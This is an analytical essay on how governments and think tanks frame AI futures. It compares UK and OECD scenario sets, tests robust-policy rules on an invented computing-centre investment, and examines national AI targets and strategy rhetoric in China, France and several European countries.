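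Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes, and the office added it to balance risks and opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out favourable futures because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would need government action, which the scenarios did not include. The office also changed scores that no longer fitted the stories. It raised the adoption score in the scenario about lost jobs from 3 to 5, because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it.

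### The OECD's trajectories and the Dutch quadrants

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a narrower set in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, varied only the capability of AI systems and described four trajectories:

- **Progress stalls.** The best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025, although companies have made them easier to use.
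- **Progress slows.** AI systems complete well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, but people still set the tasks and review important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** AI systems do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work, although robots still mostly lag behind.

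Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, used foresight methods such as horizon scanning, and extrapolated trends. They scored each trajectory on nine human abilities, from language to handling objects, and set out the evidence for and against it. They also described eight variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as AI that is highly capable on a computer but poor in the physical world. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any trajectory, and assigned no probabilities. The work fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's web page on *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

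The extrapolations make the trajectories unusually concrete. For software, the measure is the longest task, in human working time, that an AI system can finish at least half the time. If progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assume this length doubles once more and then stays at four hours. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer and the length reaches two days by mid-2030. On this reading, these figures are what-if forecasts, and the paper is exploratory because it presents four trajectories together.

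The Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank on international affairs, used the classic method of two axes. At a workshop in May 2025, people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector considered how disruptively AI might develop and how much access the Netherlands might have to it. Two axes give four quadrants, to which the institute added a third dimension, the availability of open-source models. It then kept the three futures that differed most from the present:

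- AI develops at a modest pace, and open-source models put it in everyone's hands, including those of hostile groups.
- AI develops disruptively, and the Netherlands has access to it, as do many competitors.
- AI develops disruptively, and the Netherlands depends entirely on the United States or China.

The institute left out the fourth quadrant, in which AI develops less disruptively and the Netherlands has little access to it. Leaving it out serves the aim of stretching the reader's thinking, but a security plan that works in the other three futures could still fail if little changes.

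The institute rejects prediction more strongly than the other two, calling AI forecasting "impossible as well as detrimental". That is too strong, because Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate trends inside a scenario exercise without any obvious harm, and a defence ministry still has to estimate costs such as next year's electricity bill.

### Have the slow futures already failed?

A scenario about 2030 can turn out to be wrong before 2030 in two ways. An event it depends on may not happen by the scenario's date for it, or the technology may already have passed the level the scenario describes for 2030.

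AI Disappoints, a scenario from the 2023 set, conflicts with later evidence on both investment and capability. In the scenario, AI investment collapses in 2025 and investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing. But the Government Office for Science reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year. The scenario also has AI systems still struggling in 2030 with tasks that have several steps. By February 2026, according to figures the office cites from the evaluation organisation METR, the best systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours around 50% of the time. In its update, the office accepts that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

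METR's figure of twelve hours is also three times the length that Hobbs and colleagues give for 2030 in the OECD's slowest trajectory, where progress stalls. AI systems reached twelve hours in the month the paper came out, but its evidence ended in October 2025. METR's figure for March 2024 was about four minutes, so the length had doubled roughly every three months, compared with every seven months in the trend that Hobbs and colleagues describe. The stalled trajectory is no longer plausible as a description of AI in general, although METR's measure covers only software and progress in robotics could still stall.

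The slowing trajectory is harder to judge because its "two days" is ambiguous. If it means 48 hours, AI systems were a quarter of the way there in early 2026. If it means two working days, they were already most of the way there, with four years left.

The think tank CFG published a scenario called Plateau, in which models in 2026 "still fumble basic reasoning tasks" and American investment stalls. Neither happened. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five American companies with the highest capital spending would invest a total of $736 billion in 2025 and 2026.

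Events are less likely to contradict Slow Burn, mainly because the office wrote it later. Progress slows only after 2028, so events in 2026 cannot contradict the slowdown itself. Even the lowest capability score in the new set represents systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. But the narrative describes AI systems in 2030 as limited at producing novel insights. That is already out of date in mathematics, because AI systems proved long-standing open conjectures during 2026. A slowdown by 2030 remains possible, and a department that uses Slow Burn should start it from a higher level of capability.

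### One investment, five futures

Suppose the UK government is considering spending £2 billion on a national computing centre. It would open in 2029 and rent computing time to researchers, public services and British firms, so that they could run advanced AI without relying on foreign data centres. The policy is invented, but Canada promised something similar in its 2026 strategy.

Officials can order everything now, or they can secure the site, planning permission and grid connection, buy a first batch of chips, and decide on the rest in 2028. The table compares both options with not building it at all, which counts as zero. The second column summarises what the Government Office for Science wrote about computing power. The numbers are invented and show net benefit in hundreds of millions of pounds.

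| Scenario | Computing power in the narrative | Build everything now | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Does not limit adoption | −4 | −1 |
| Open Frontier | Conflict in East Asia restricts chip supply | +3 | +1 |
| Augmented Growth | Demand outgrows data centres and the electricity grid | +6 | +4 |
| Transformation Economy | British users rely on European cloud companies, and profits leave the country | +4 | +3 |
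| Take-Off | Investors pour money into British AI infrastructure | +1 | 0 |

In Slow Burn the centre would be partly empty, because firms that want AI can already get it cheaply. The government would lose less under the staged plan, since another user could buy a site with a grid connection. In Open Frontier an early order is worth more, because the conflict cannot delay chips bought before it starts. The centre is most valuable in Augmented Growth, where organisations have to ration their use of AI. In Take-Off private companies would probably build the capacity anyway, and a British centre could not get the best American models any sooner.

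In the Transformation Economy narrative, Britain is short of computing power because of high energy prices and planning constraints. A public centre would face both problems, so money alone might not be enough. That is a reason to begin with the site and the grid connection whichever plan the government chooses.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, scarce computing power somewhat limits how many jobs firms can automate. If the government makes computing power plentiful, more clerks may lose their jobs sooner. A ministry would miss this effect if it assessed the centre only against the centre's own objective.

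### The case for robust policies

The argument for this kind of testing runs as follows:

1. Nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on how AI will develop.
2. A policy designed for one future may fail badly in another.
3. Some policies do acceptably well in all the futures considered.
4. So governments should prefer those to a policy that is the best in one future and poor in the rest.

The first premise has fair support, since the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. The fourth step is vague, because "acceptably well" can mean different things. One rule is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In the invented example, the worst cases are −4 for building everything, −1 for building in stages and 0 for not building, so this rule leads to not building. It always does so when every project can lose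 money in at least one scenario.

A better rule is to keep the largest regret as small as possible, where regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best option would have achieved there. The government's largest regret is 4 if it builds everything (in Slow Burn), 6 if it builds nothing (in Augmented Growth) and 2 if it builds in stages, so under this rule it would build in stages.

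A critic can object that nothing can be prioritised without probabilities, and that the staged plan wins only if we ignore how likely each scenario is. If all five scenarios are equally likely, building everything now yields 2 on average and building in stages yields only 1.4. A treasury with several good projects and one budget has to make such comparisons.

One reply is that planners rarely need a full set of probabilities. If the other four scenarios are equally likely, building everything beats building in stages unless the chance of Slow Burn exceeds one in three. The minister only has to judge whether it does, and officials can watch for evidence until 2028. The Government Office for Science similarly tells departments to ask which measurements would show the country moving towards one future or another.

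This reply only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to judge whether the chance is above or below a third. The office makes such judgements, although it puts the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. In its main findings, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which implies that the competition among many companies and countries in Open Frontier is unlikely. Departments make such judgements too. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. After 2026 this choice looks sensible, but it is a forecast, and stating it as a probability would let other people challenge it.

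A policy that works in five scenarios may still fail in a future that the scenario writers left out. The new UK set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it, although the office admits that law, culture or restricted access could lead to one. In that future, the computing centre might well have few users. Some sets are also loosely defined. CFG arranged its scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and admits that it did not define either dimension precisely.

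Defenders can answer that a published method lets anyone build the missing case. A department can take the six uncertainties, set capability to 5 and adoption to 1, and write its own narrative. The office also suggests testing plans against shocks, unlikely events that no scenario includes. These are good answers for a department with time and staff, but one that uses the five scenarios unchanged will overlook whatever they omit.

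In 2023 the office commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios, and some thought AI Disappoints would be ideal because it combined high safety with tight constraints. Officials might also pick a favourite, and plan for the scenario they like or the one that sounds most familiar. Scenario names can encourage this, and replacing "Wild West" with "Open Frontier" probably reduced the problem. The testing grid helps more, because a team has to fill in every column, including the uncomfortable ones. But the office also invites readers to consider which scenario is best for the UK and how their work could bring it about. This is useful, but it moves from an exploratory framing to a normative one, and a team that does it first may find it hard to take the other scenarios seriously.

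Robustness also tends to favour policies that nobody opposes. The Government Office for Science drew three "low regret" areas from the 2023 scenarios: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI, and closer international collaboration. All three are broad, and the list does not include their cost or what a government should give up to pay for them. International agreements would also be hardest to get in the futures where a British government would most want them, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which both score only 1 for cooperation.

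### "Not a statement of government policy"

Both UK documents carry a recurring notice that they are not statements of government policy. Hobbs and colleagues state that their paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. Clingendael is a think tank and does not set government policy.

The notice lets officials explore sensitive scenarios in public. In Transformation Economy, the UK depends on two American companies, unemployment reaches recession levels, and the United States might later nationalise its AI companies and restrict access to them. A minister who presented this as the government's view could alarm investors and annoy an ally.

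The notice also means that no department has to run the tests, or explain itself if its plans fail them. The office reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them, and it wants the new set to become a shared baseline for long-term planning. In its one detailed case, from the health department, the office describes how officials adapted the scenarios and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result.

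A scenario set shows what some officials were able to imagine, but not that their government planned for it. On this reading, the two UK sets are the clearest examples of exploratory framing here, but a researcher who counted them as evidence about UK strategy would attribute to the government a commitment that it expressly declined to make. Evidence about strategy has to come from the strategy itself, such as a budget that officials can scale up or down, or a date on which they must review a decision.

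## Normative framing: what should happen

Governments publish their scenarios with a disclaimer but present their goals as their own. Normative passages vary widely in how far they commit a government.

Officials sometimes set a target with a date and intermediate steps, as China's cabinet, the State Council, did in July 2017. Sometimes they offer a vision of the country they would like without a route to it, as President Macron did in a speech on AI at the Collège de France in March 2018. They may also describe a future they want to secure or avoid. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), which compares strategy documents from four countries, quotes American examples of both. In 2018 the Trump administration promised that the United States would remain the global leader in AI. The defence department warned that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards.

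Anyone can check a target with clear terms when its date arrives, but nobody can say in which year a vision failed. A government that wants to keep its lead has to succeed every year, and success produces no visible change. This aim differs from the "preserving" scenarios of Börjeson and colleagues, in which planners may want a large change but expect existing institutions to deliver it. Sorting passages into targets, visions and aims to keep a lead requires interpretation, and one document can contain all three.

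### China's three steps

China's State Council set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The table follows the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
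| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading throughout; China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

Planners who backcast would start with the 2030 goal, ask what must be true in 2025 to reach it, and then ask what must be true in 2020 to get to that point. The three steps for the rules do build on one another, from norms in a few areas to laws to a fuller body of law. The financial targets look more like a growth curve. Meeting them would require the core industry to grow by about 21% a year from 2020 to 2030. The State Council does not explain why world leadership needs an industry of one trillion yuan rather than half or twice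 that.

Backcasting also needs a starting point, because it works backward from a goal to the present. The State Council gave no figure for 2017. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from the research firm iiMedia. By that estimate, the 2020 target was a tenfold increase in three years.

The measures fill most of the plan. Researchers are to work on eight basic theories and eight key technologies. Universities are to establish AI majors and admit more doctoral students, small firms are to get tax incentives, and officials are to build industrial parks and a public pool of AI patents. The State Council tied hardly any of these measures to 2020, 2025 or 2030, so if China missed its 2025 goals, the plan would not show which measure should have come earlier. The State Council left the scheduling for later,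 telling officials to divide up the tasks, assign them to responsible bodies, draw up schedules and assess progress every year. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *National New Generation AI Plan*, records no evaluation.

Translators of China's AI plan disagreed about it in Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). Rogier Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" because it lacked an objective as simple and clear as sending someone to the Moon and back. He saw it as a wish list with little on how to fulfil it beyond spending money. Elsa Kania found "an extensive and detailed agenda". Both are right, since the plan is detailed about what to work on but vague about the order.

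The industry ministry came closer to working backwards from the 2030 goal. In December 2017 it published an action plan for the first step alone, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, face recognition in complex moving scenes was to be correct more than 90% of the time, and neural network chips were to reach 128 trillion operations per second. In 2018 officials invited companies to apply for support to develop listed technologies, using the forms in CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*. The 2030 goal is therefore connected to company applications, but only through three documents and for three of the thirteen years. Some of the connections are also weak. The ministry wanted smart televisions to pass 90% market penetration by 2020, which is hard to see as a condition for leading the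 world in AI theory.

In Börjeson and colleagues' terms, China's plan has transforming aims but mostly preserving means. The State Council wanted AI used throughout the economy, public services and defence, yet it told officials to make full use of existing funds, research bases and talent programmes.

### A renaissance, and AI for all

Macron told his audience that the AI revolution was already under way, not 50 or 60 years off, and promised to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs", a goal that cannot be dated or measured. He also warned against an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control instead of freedom.

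The parliamentary report of the same month, by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, was more practical. In the web edition, AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, Villani's team asked for more resources for public research and wanted the AI sector to make ecology its first priority. They thought France and Europe would not necessarily need a "European-style Google", and they recommended an aggressive policy of opening up data. According to George Washington University's *France AI Strategy*, the main goals include a research network to stop a brain drain and a laboratory to study changes in work. France also planned to invest €1.5 billion by 2022, according to the magazine European Scientist.

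On this reading, each government left out a different part of a backcast. China set dates for its end states but not for its measures, while France had measures and a dated budget but no end state that an auditor could identify.

Smaller and poorer countries often aim for something other than world leadership in AI. Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*, compared the missions in 14 national strategies. American, Chinese and British officials wrote about leading the world. Singapore's officials wrote about using AI in the sectors that matter most to its citizens and businesses, a goal the country can reach whatever the United States and China do. India, the poorest of the 14 per person, chose the phrase "AI for All", which names who should benefit but not what they should get or when, so it is a vision and close to a principle.

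India's government has a target for national income by 2035. Its claim that AI could add $1.7 trillion looks like that target minus the expected income. If so, the calculation is incomplete backcasting, since it starts from the desired future and works out the gap but doesn't identify the steps that would close it. The claim would have been honest if the government had presented it as a goal ("we need another $1.7 trillion and want AI to supply it").

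### What an imaginary adds to a goal

Two governments could both want a trillion-yuan AI industry but have quite different visions of the society it should help create. Scholars of science and technology call these broader visions "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for shared public visions of a desirable society reached through a technology.

An imaginary includes ideas about who governs, who is served and what counts as order. The State Council expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. China could achieve either this monitoring or its trillion-yuan industry without the other, so a list of targets would leave the monitoring out. An imaginary also includes what people fear, so Macron's includes the Orwellian syndrome as well as the renaissance.

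In a passage that Bareis and Katzenbach quote, Jasanoff and Kim also write that imaginaries always accompany active exercises of state power, such as choosing priorities, allocating funds and investing in infrastructure. By that standard, a minister's vision is not an imaginary unless the state acts on it. France's vision qualifies because funding followed it.

By definition, an imaginary is shared, but strategy documents show only what future a government presents as desirable, not whether its citizens agree. Bareis and Katzenbach acknowledge that later research more often found multiple, contested imaginaries than uniform visions of the state. Imaginaries are also harder to code than goals. A coder can find a goal in one sentence but has to interpret a whole document to find an imaginary, and two coders may well find different ones.

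### Can a target bring itself about?

The main argument for announcing targets is that the announcement itself helps:

1. A public goal tells firms, agencies and universities what the others will be working towards, so it coordinates them.
2. Coordinated effort makes the goal more likely to come true.
3. So a stated goal is partly self-realising.

This differs from Merton's bank run, in which depositors have to believe the forecast. A university only has to believe that others will act, so it can open an AI department because it expects grants, even if it privately doubts that China will lead the world in 2030.

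China offers good evidence of a kind of coordination. The British innovation foundation Nesta counted more than 20 provinces that had issued a total of at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, found more than 6,000 local policies mentioning AI between 2017 and May 2023. By CSET's account, the number of alliances linking local governments, companies and universities doubled after 2017, reaching 190 in 2019. Academic and business leaders formed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with backing from Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, ByteDance and others, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local*. Money seems to have mattered more than orders, as Cheng (2025) finds that local governments rely on financial support to bring AI firms into line with the central government's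 objectives.

It is less clear that the provinces were coordinating on the same future. Khanal and colleagues found that the State Council's plan mentioned competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security 8 times, while all the provincial plans together mentioned competition or competitiveness 11 times and national security 4 times. Officials in Anhui justified their plan by pointing out that other provinces already had one. Provinces also wrote far more about applications than about basic theory, although the State Council had listed weak basic theory among China's main gaps. A defender can reply that people can work toward the same goal for different reasons, and that rivalry between provinces is an easy way to motivate them.

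Rivalry also produces waste. In Khanal and colleagues' table, the provincial targets for the core AI industry in 2020 add up to 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target. The total is rough, because they estimated four of the figures from targets for other years, and Shanghai counted "important" AI industry instead of core. But even without Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the targets of the other eight places add up to 142 billion yuan, almost the whole national target. Nesta judged Sichuan's target infeasible because it was double that of Beijing, which had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Overeager local governments had already caused overinvestment in solar panels.

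The second premise is weaker, because much of the effort came before the goal. Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), and Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the State Council did. Two of the plan's translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, expected Chinese firms to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of the plan. A fair test would compare similar places with and without a target. China doesn't allow that comparison, since the seven provinces and regions that had no such plan by May 2023 include Tibet and Ningxia, which are very different from Shanghai.

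### Three times the target

If setting a target helps to achieve it, the effect should be visible in China. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the industry minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025. The target for that year was 400 billion yuan, and the industry had also passed its 2030 target five years early.

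This fits the argument poorly. Officials who steer by a target should end up near it, and exceeding it by a factor of three suggests that something else drove the growth. Large language models presumably account for much of it. The State Council listed natural language processing last among its eight key technologies, after swarm intelligence and virtual reality, though the order may not reflect priority.

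The other explanation is that the number measures something different from what the State Council meant in 2017. The Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026) reports 713.1 billion yuan of core AI revenue for the province in 2025. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts that city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan. Together they exceed 1.26 trillion yuan, which would leave almost nothing for Beijing, Shenzhen and the rest of the country if all three figures used the same definition.

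The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry is no easier to assess. Xinhua Silk Road put the core industry at 68.6 billion yuan in 2018, but a vice-minister put it at only 51 billion in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). China Services Info reported 77 billion for the first half of 2020, a pace that would just have met the target. A research centre under a state institute put the whole AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% in a year (Xinhua, 2021). That implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure. Whether China missed its target, narrowly met it or doubled it depends on where officials draw the line between core and other AI firms, which Nesta calls fuzzy. Even the State Council's most exact-looking goals can't be measured without a definition, and "the world's primary AI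 innovation center" has never been defined.

Local officials in China have a stake in the figures they report. Khanal and colleagues note that the central leadership closely monitors how local leaders perform against its mandates. Nesta cites an analysis of an earlier industrial plan, Made in China 2025, which found that local authorities overstated the funds they had collected to signal compliance, and often spent much less than they had pledged. Tianjin's widely quoted $15 billion AI fund was a pledge rather than actual spending, and nobody has to report the shortfall as a missed target.

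Governments can also drop goals openly. Bareis and Katzenbach note that American AI policy changed substantially after the 2016 election, and a firm that had planned around the old policy would have learned to trust the new one less. Officials can protect themselves by setting targets they can hardly miss. Zhejiang now wants 1.2 trillion yuan by 2030, which requires growth of about 11% a year, but its core AI industry grew by 20% in 2025. Such a target gives companies little reason to change what they are doing.

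### Whose preferred future?

"China wants" and "France wants" are shorthand for what the drafters wanted. Creemers thought that some phrases in the Chinese plan were there to placate officials in a bureaucracy that needed consensus. Triolo and Webster saw the science ministry, which was losing influence, as the driving force. The plan treats public agreement as something for officials to produce afterwards, rather than as the starting point it would be in a consultation. Under the heading "public opinion guidance", the State Council told officials to use old and new media to make the healthy development of AI "a consensus in all of society".

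France consulted more people. According to France Stratégie, the government's policy planning body, two ministers' offices brought together public institutions, researchers, established businesses and start-ups for two months of working groups on the 2017 guidelines. Villani's mission held hearings and took contributions for more than six months, according to IRIS's *Villani's Report* (2018). Of the six members named in Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, four held posts at the French Digital Council, one was a computer scientist and one was an engineer for the defence procurement agency. These people know the subject, and most would expect to work with AI whatever the report recommended.

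Canada received thousands of submissions in the consultation for its 2026 strategy, which shows that people could express their views. Finding out whether they influenced the goals would require comparing the goals before and after the consultation, and checking whether a target such as 60% business adoption was changed or dropped because of the submissions. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) argues that ethical language in a strategy does not by itself show that affected people can influence decisions. Tran would also ask who can revise a commitment once circumstances change, which for most targets is the ministry that set them.

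Some participants in the British scenario workshops of 2023 preferred the future in which AI disappoints, a small hint of what citizens might say if offered a wider choice of futures. Most national strategies aim for leadership in AI, and a government that asked its citizens only how to achieve it would not have learned of this preference.

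## Documents that combine the framings

Governments that say they want to lead in AI usually add that AI will transform the economy whatever anyone does, that the country could gain or lose a great deal, and that the government therefore has to act. Such a document contains a forecast, an uncertainty and a goal, sometimes in one sentence, so classifying it as only one of these leaves out the other two.

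### From "inevitable" to "we must act"

Bareis and Katzenbach examined how these parts fit together in 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They chose documents that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially published as an AI strategy and that contained some measures, with an exception for a 2021 announcement by the Biden administration. The collection includes China's 2017 plan and Germany's 2018 strategy, but also Macron's speech, a French website, an American executive order and the summary of a White House summit with industry.

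Based on a close reading of all the documents, the study groups their recurring themes into four building blocks: AI is inevitable, AI is necessary, its effects are uncertain, and leaders must act. It then examines how the blocks support one another. It does not count how often each block appears or report whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The study is good evidence that the pattern exists in all four countries, but not of how much of any document it takes up.

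The four blocks can be set out as an argument:

1. AI will transform society, whatever any one government does.
2. A country that does not advance in AI will lose prosperity, security and influence.
3. Nobody can foresee all the effects, which may be very good or very bad.
4. So national leaders must act to secure the good effects and prevent the bad ones.

On this reading, the argument uses all three framings. The first premise is a forecast, and the second is a what-if forecast. The third leans towards exploration, although the writers express hopes and fears and rarely work out alternative futures. The conclusion is normative and depends on all three premises, because a government that doubted the second could wait, and one that doubted the third would see no future it could steer.

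The evidence for the first block is weaker than for the others. The State Council wrote that AI "will profoundly change human society and life". But President Trump spoke of technological revolutions that "could improve virtually every aspect" of Americans' lives, and his technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Americans could "take hold of the future and make it our own". These statements are confident but not fatalistic. Later authors tend to leave out this distinction. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), for instance, summarises the finding by saying that all four countries present AI as inevitable and disruptive.

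### If the path is fixed, what can leaders do?

Bareis and Katzenbach call the turn to leadership "a somewhat inconsistent departure" from the earlier claims, because it is hard to see what leaders could shape if AI is an unstoppable historical force. Macron made both claims in quick succession, saying that the revolution "is happening today" and that "we have to choose".

The first two premises conflict in a similar way. If every society is bound to adopt AI, the failure to adopt it that the American defence department warns about cannot happen.

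The best reply to both problems is that the adoption of AI may be fixed while its form, and each country's place in it, remain open. A mayor in 1910 could not have stopped the spread of the car but could decide where cars drove, how fast, and whether the trams kept their tracks. Bareis and Katzenbach similarly conclude that governments take adoption for granted and claim the power to direct it. The four governments also imagined quite different results. German officials linked industrial AI to self-determination and participation, the Trump administration to free markets and the American worker, and the Chinese government to social order.

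This reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that adoption is fixed, and governments' own targets suggest it isn't. Canada's target for business adoption, for example, would be pointless if firms were certain to reach it by 2034 anyway. A defender could say that adoption is certain but its date is not. That is a much weaker claim, and a country with good reasons to wait could accept it.

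The other difficulty is that "AI" covers many uses, and the spread of AI in general does not decide whether any particular use is adopted. A police force can refuse to use face recognition in a country where every office uses chatbots. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the researcher Julia Powles, who complained that the aim is always to fix AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all". Strategy writers who rely on the reply would have to say which uses they consider settled and which the public may still reject.

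### Fear and hope in 22 European strategies

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied a larger set of documents to learn how their writers try to move readers to act. The set contains 22 strategies from 21 European countries (Finland had two), 1,068 pages in all, published between September 2017 and February 2020. "Entrainment" is the paper's term for readers coming to share a text's outlook, in feeling as well as in thought.

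One study found three narratives in national AI strategies. The first attaches social values to AI, for example by saying that it should serve people. The second makes AI feel familiar and national, as when the Czech government pointed out that a Czech writer had coined the word "robot". The third combines hope with fear and assigns responsibility to companies, teachers, universities and others. Belgium's strategy, for example, promises that AI can "set us free" for family and creativity, then warns that "we are at risk of falling behind".

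Bucher and colleagues also learned how people write such documents. Over six months, one of them took part in three committees that were drafting AI strategies. They also interviewed three policy experts who had worked on several strategies. One adviser said the drafters had wanted to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled that a president had imposed the rhetoric in one country, and that drafters had drawn on the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. Drafters also wanted to calm people, because the first adviser thought media "hysteria" about AI had become unbearable.

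Bucher and colleagues report that their interviewees repeatedly said strategies present AI as inevitable in order to legitimise later action. This supports Bareis and Katzenbach with evidence from people who helped to write the strategies, which the documents alone cannot provide. The evidence is still thin, because three people cannot represent 21 governments, and Bucher and colleagues used the interviews mainly for context and to check their interpretations. The two studies are also not fully independent, because the same Norwegian research grant supported both, and both cover France and Germany.

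They also checked their reading with software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral by their words. Positive language predominated, but most strategies had recurring negative sentences, which came early in Iceland's strategy, late in Germany's and throughout Belgium's and Austria's. The software's designers built it for social media posts, so it may count a sentence about using AI to fight crime as negative. The scores therefore support the claim that positive and negative language alternate, but they are weak evidence of whether the negative sentences are warnings.

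On this reading, a strategy that describes both a bad and a good future usually contains two what-if forecasts rather than an exploration. The bad future follows from inaction and the good one from action, so the choice between them is obvious. An exploratory treatment would also include the cases a finance ministry would most want to see before spending the money: one in which the country invests heavily and falls behind anyway, and one in which it waits and then buys better systems for less.

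Bucher and colleagues did not measure what readers felt or did. They also recognise that they concentrated on emotion, although the claim that AI is unstoppable makes the emotional appeals coherent. If AI were optional, falling behind would not be frightening. They want researchers to study whether this claim narrows political debate about other possible futures.

### Does funding lock in the imagined future?

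Bareis and Katzenbach argue that strategies help to produce the futures they describe. In their account, once a government has funded an imagined future, ministries, companies and universities build projects and organisations around it. Those organisations then have reasons to continue, politicians have staked their reputations on success, and other paths become harder to take. They quote the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who describe how an option becomes a promise, then a requirement, and finally something others must support.

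The article states its claim about lock-in more strongly in the abstract than in the body. In the abstract, strategies "yield a performative lock-in function", while in the body, funding creates a path dependency that "might even lead to lock-in effects". The article also expects resistance, patent disputes and sudden changes of government to disrupt the process. Its evidence supports only the cautious version, because it analysed what governments wrote and did not track spending after the strategies were published. *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025), a dissertation that includes the article, repeats that governments help to bring about the futures they fund. It extends the analysis to military AI but does not test for lock-in.

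A researcher who wanted to demonstrate lock-in would need to show three things:

- **The money followed the vision.** German industry was strong in manufacturing long before 2018. A strategy that emphasised AI in factories may simply have described where the money would have gone anyway.
- **The funded path became harder to leave.** Evidence could include contracts that a ministry could not cancel, staff whose skills had no other use, or a better alternative that officials rejected because of what they had already spent.
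- **A similar country with a different vision ended up elsewhere.** France and Germany are possible candidates, since French officials favoured health and transport where German ones favoured manufacturing, although their economies also differ in other ways.

The arrival of powerful language models after 2022 gave every government a reason to change course, and Egypt did. The first edition of the Government of Egypt's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the president launched in 2021, had four pillars: AI in government, AI for development, training, and foreign relations. The second edition, covering 2025 to 2030, centres its vision on developing a national foundation model (a large, general model that developers adapt to many tasks). The government explains that large models have completely changed the path of the AI industry.

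This is a minor counterexample to a strong lock-in claim. The government's list of achievements under the first strategy includes a computer with 68 graphics processors, and equipment on that scale would commit hardly anyone to a particular course. Lock-in seems more likely where governments have paid for chip factories, large data centres or whole university departments.

### Two questions instead of three boxes

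Sorting passages into predictive, exploratory and normative means choosing one label, even when a passage fits two. Minkkinen and colleagues instead classify foresight work by how unpredictable the people doing it think the future is and how much they want to change it. Their typology has three levels for the first criterion and two for the second, which gives six frames.

| | Low perceived unpredictability | Medium | High |
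|---|---|---|---|
| **Pursuing change** | Planning: work out the steps to a chosen outcome | Visionary: set broad goals and steer an uncertain future towards them | Transformative: try new paths now without fixing an outcome |
| **Exploring and preparing** | Predictive: calculate or judge probabilities | Scenaric: describe alternatives without probabilities | Critical: question present assumptions about the future |

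Minkkinen and colleagues began with five dimensions of how people think about the future: time horizon, belief in one's own influence, openness to alternatives, awareness of connections, and concern for others. Treating each as high or low would have given 32 types, so they merged four of the dimensions into the two axes and left out time. They split unpredictability into three levels because some futures researchers think that even offering a set of plausible scenarios assumes too much knowledge, and instead question present assumptions or experiment with new ways of acting.

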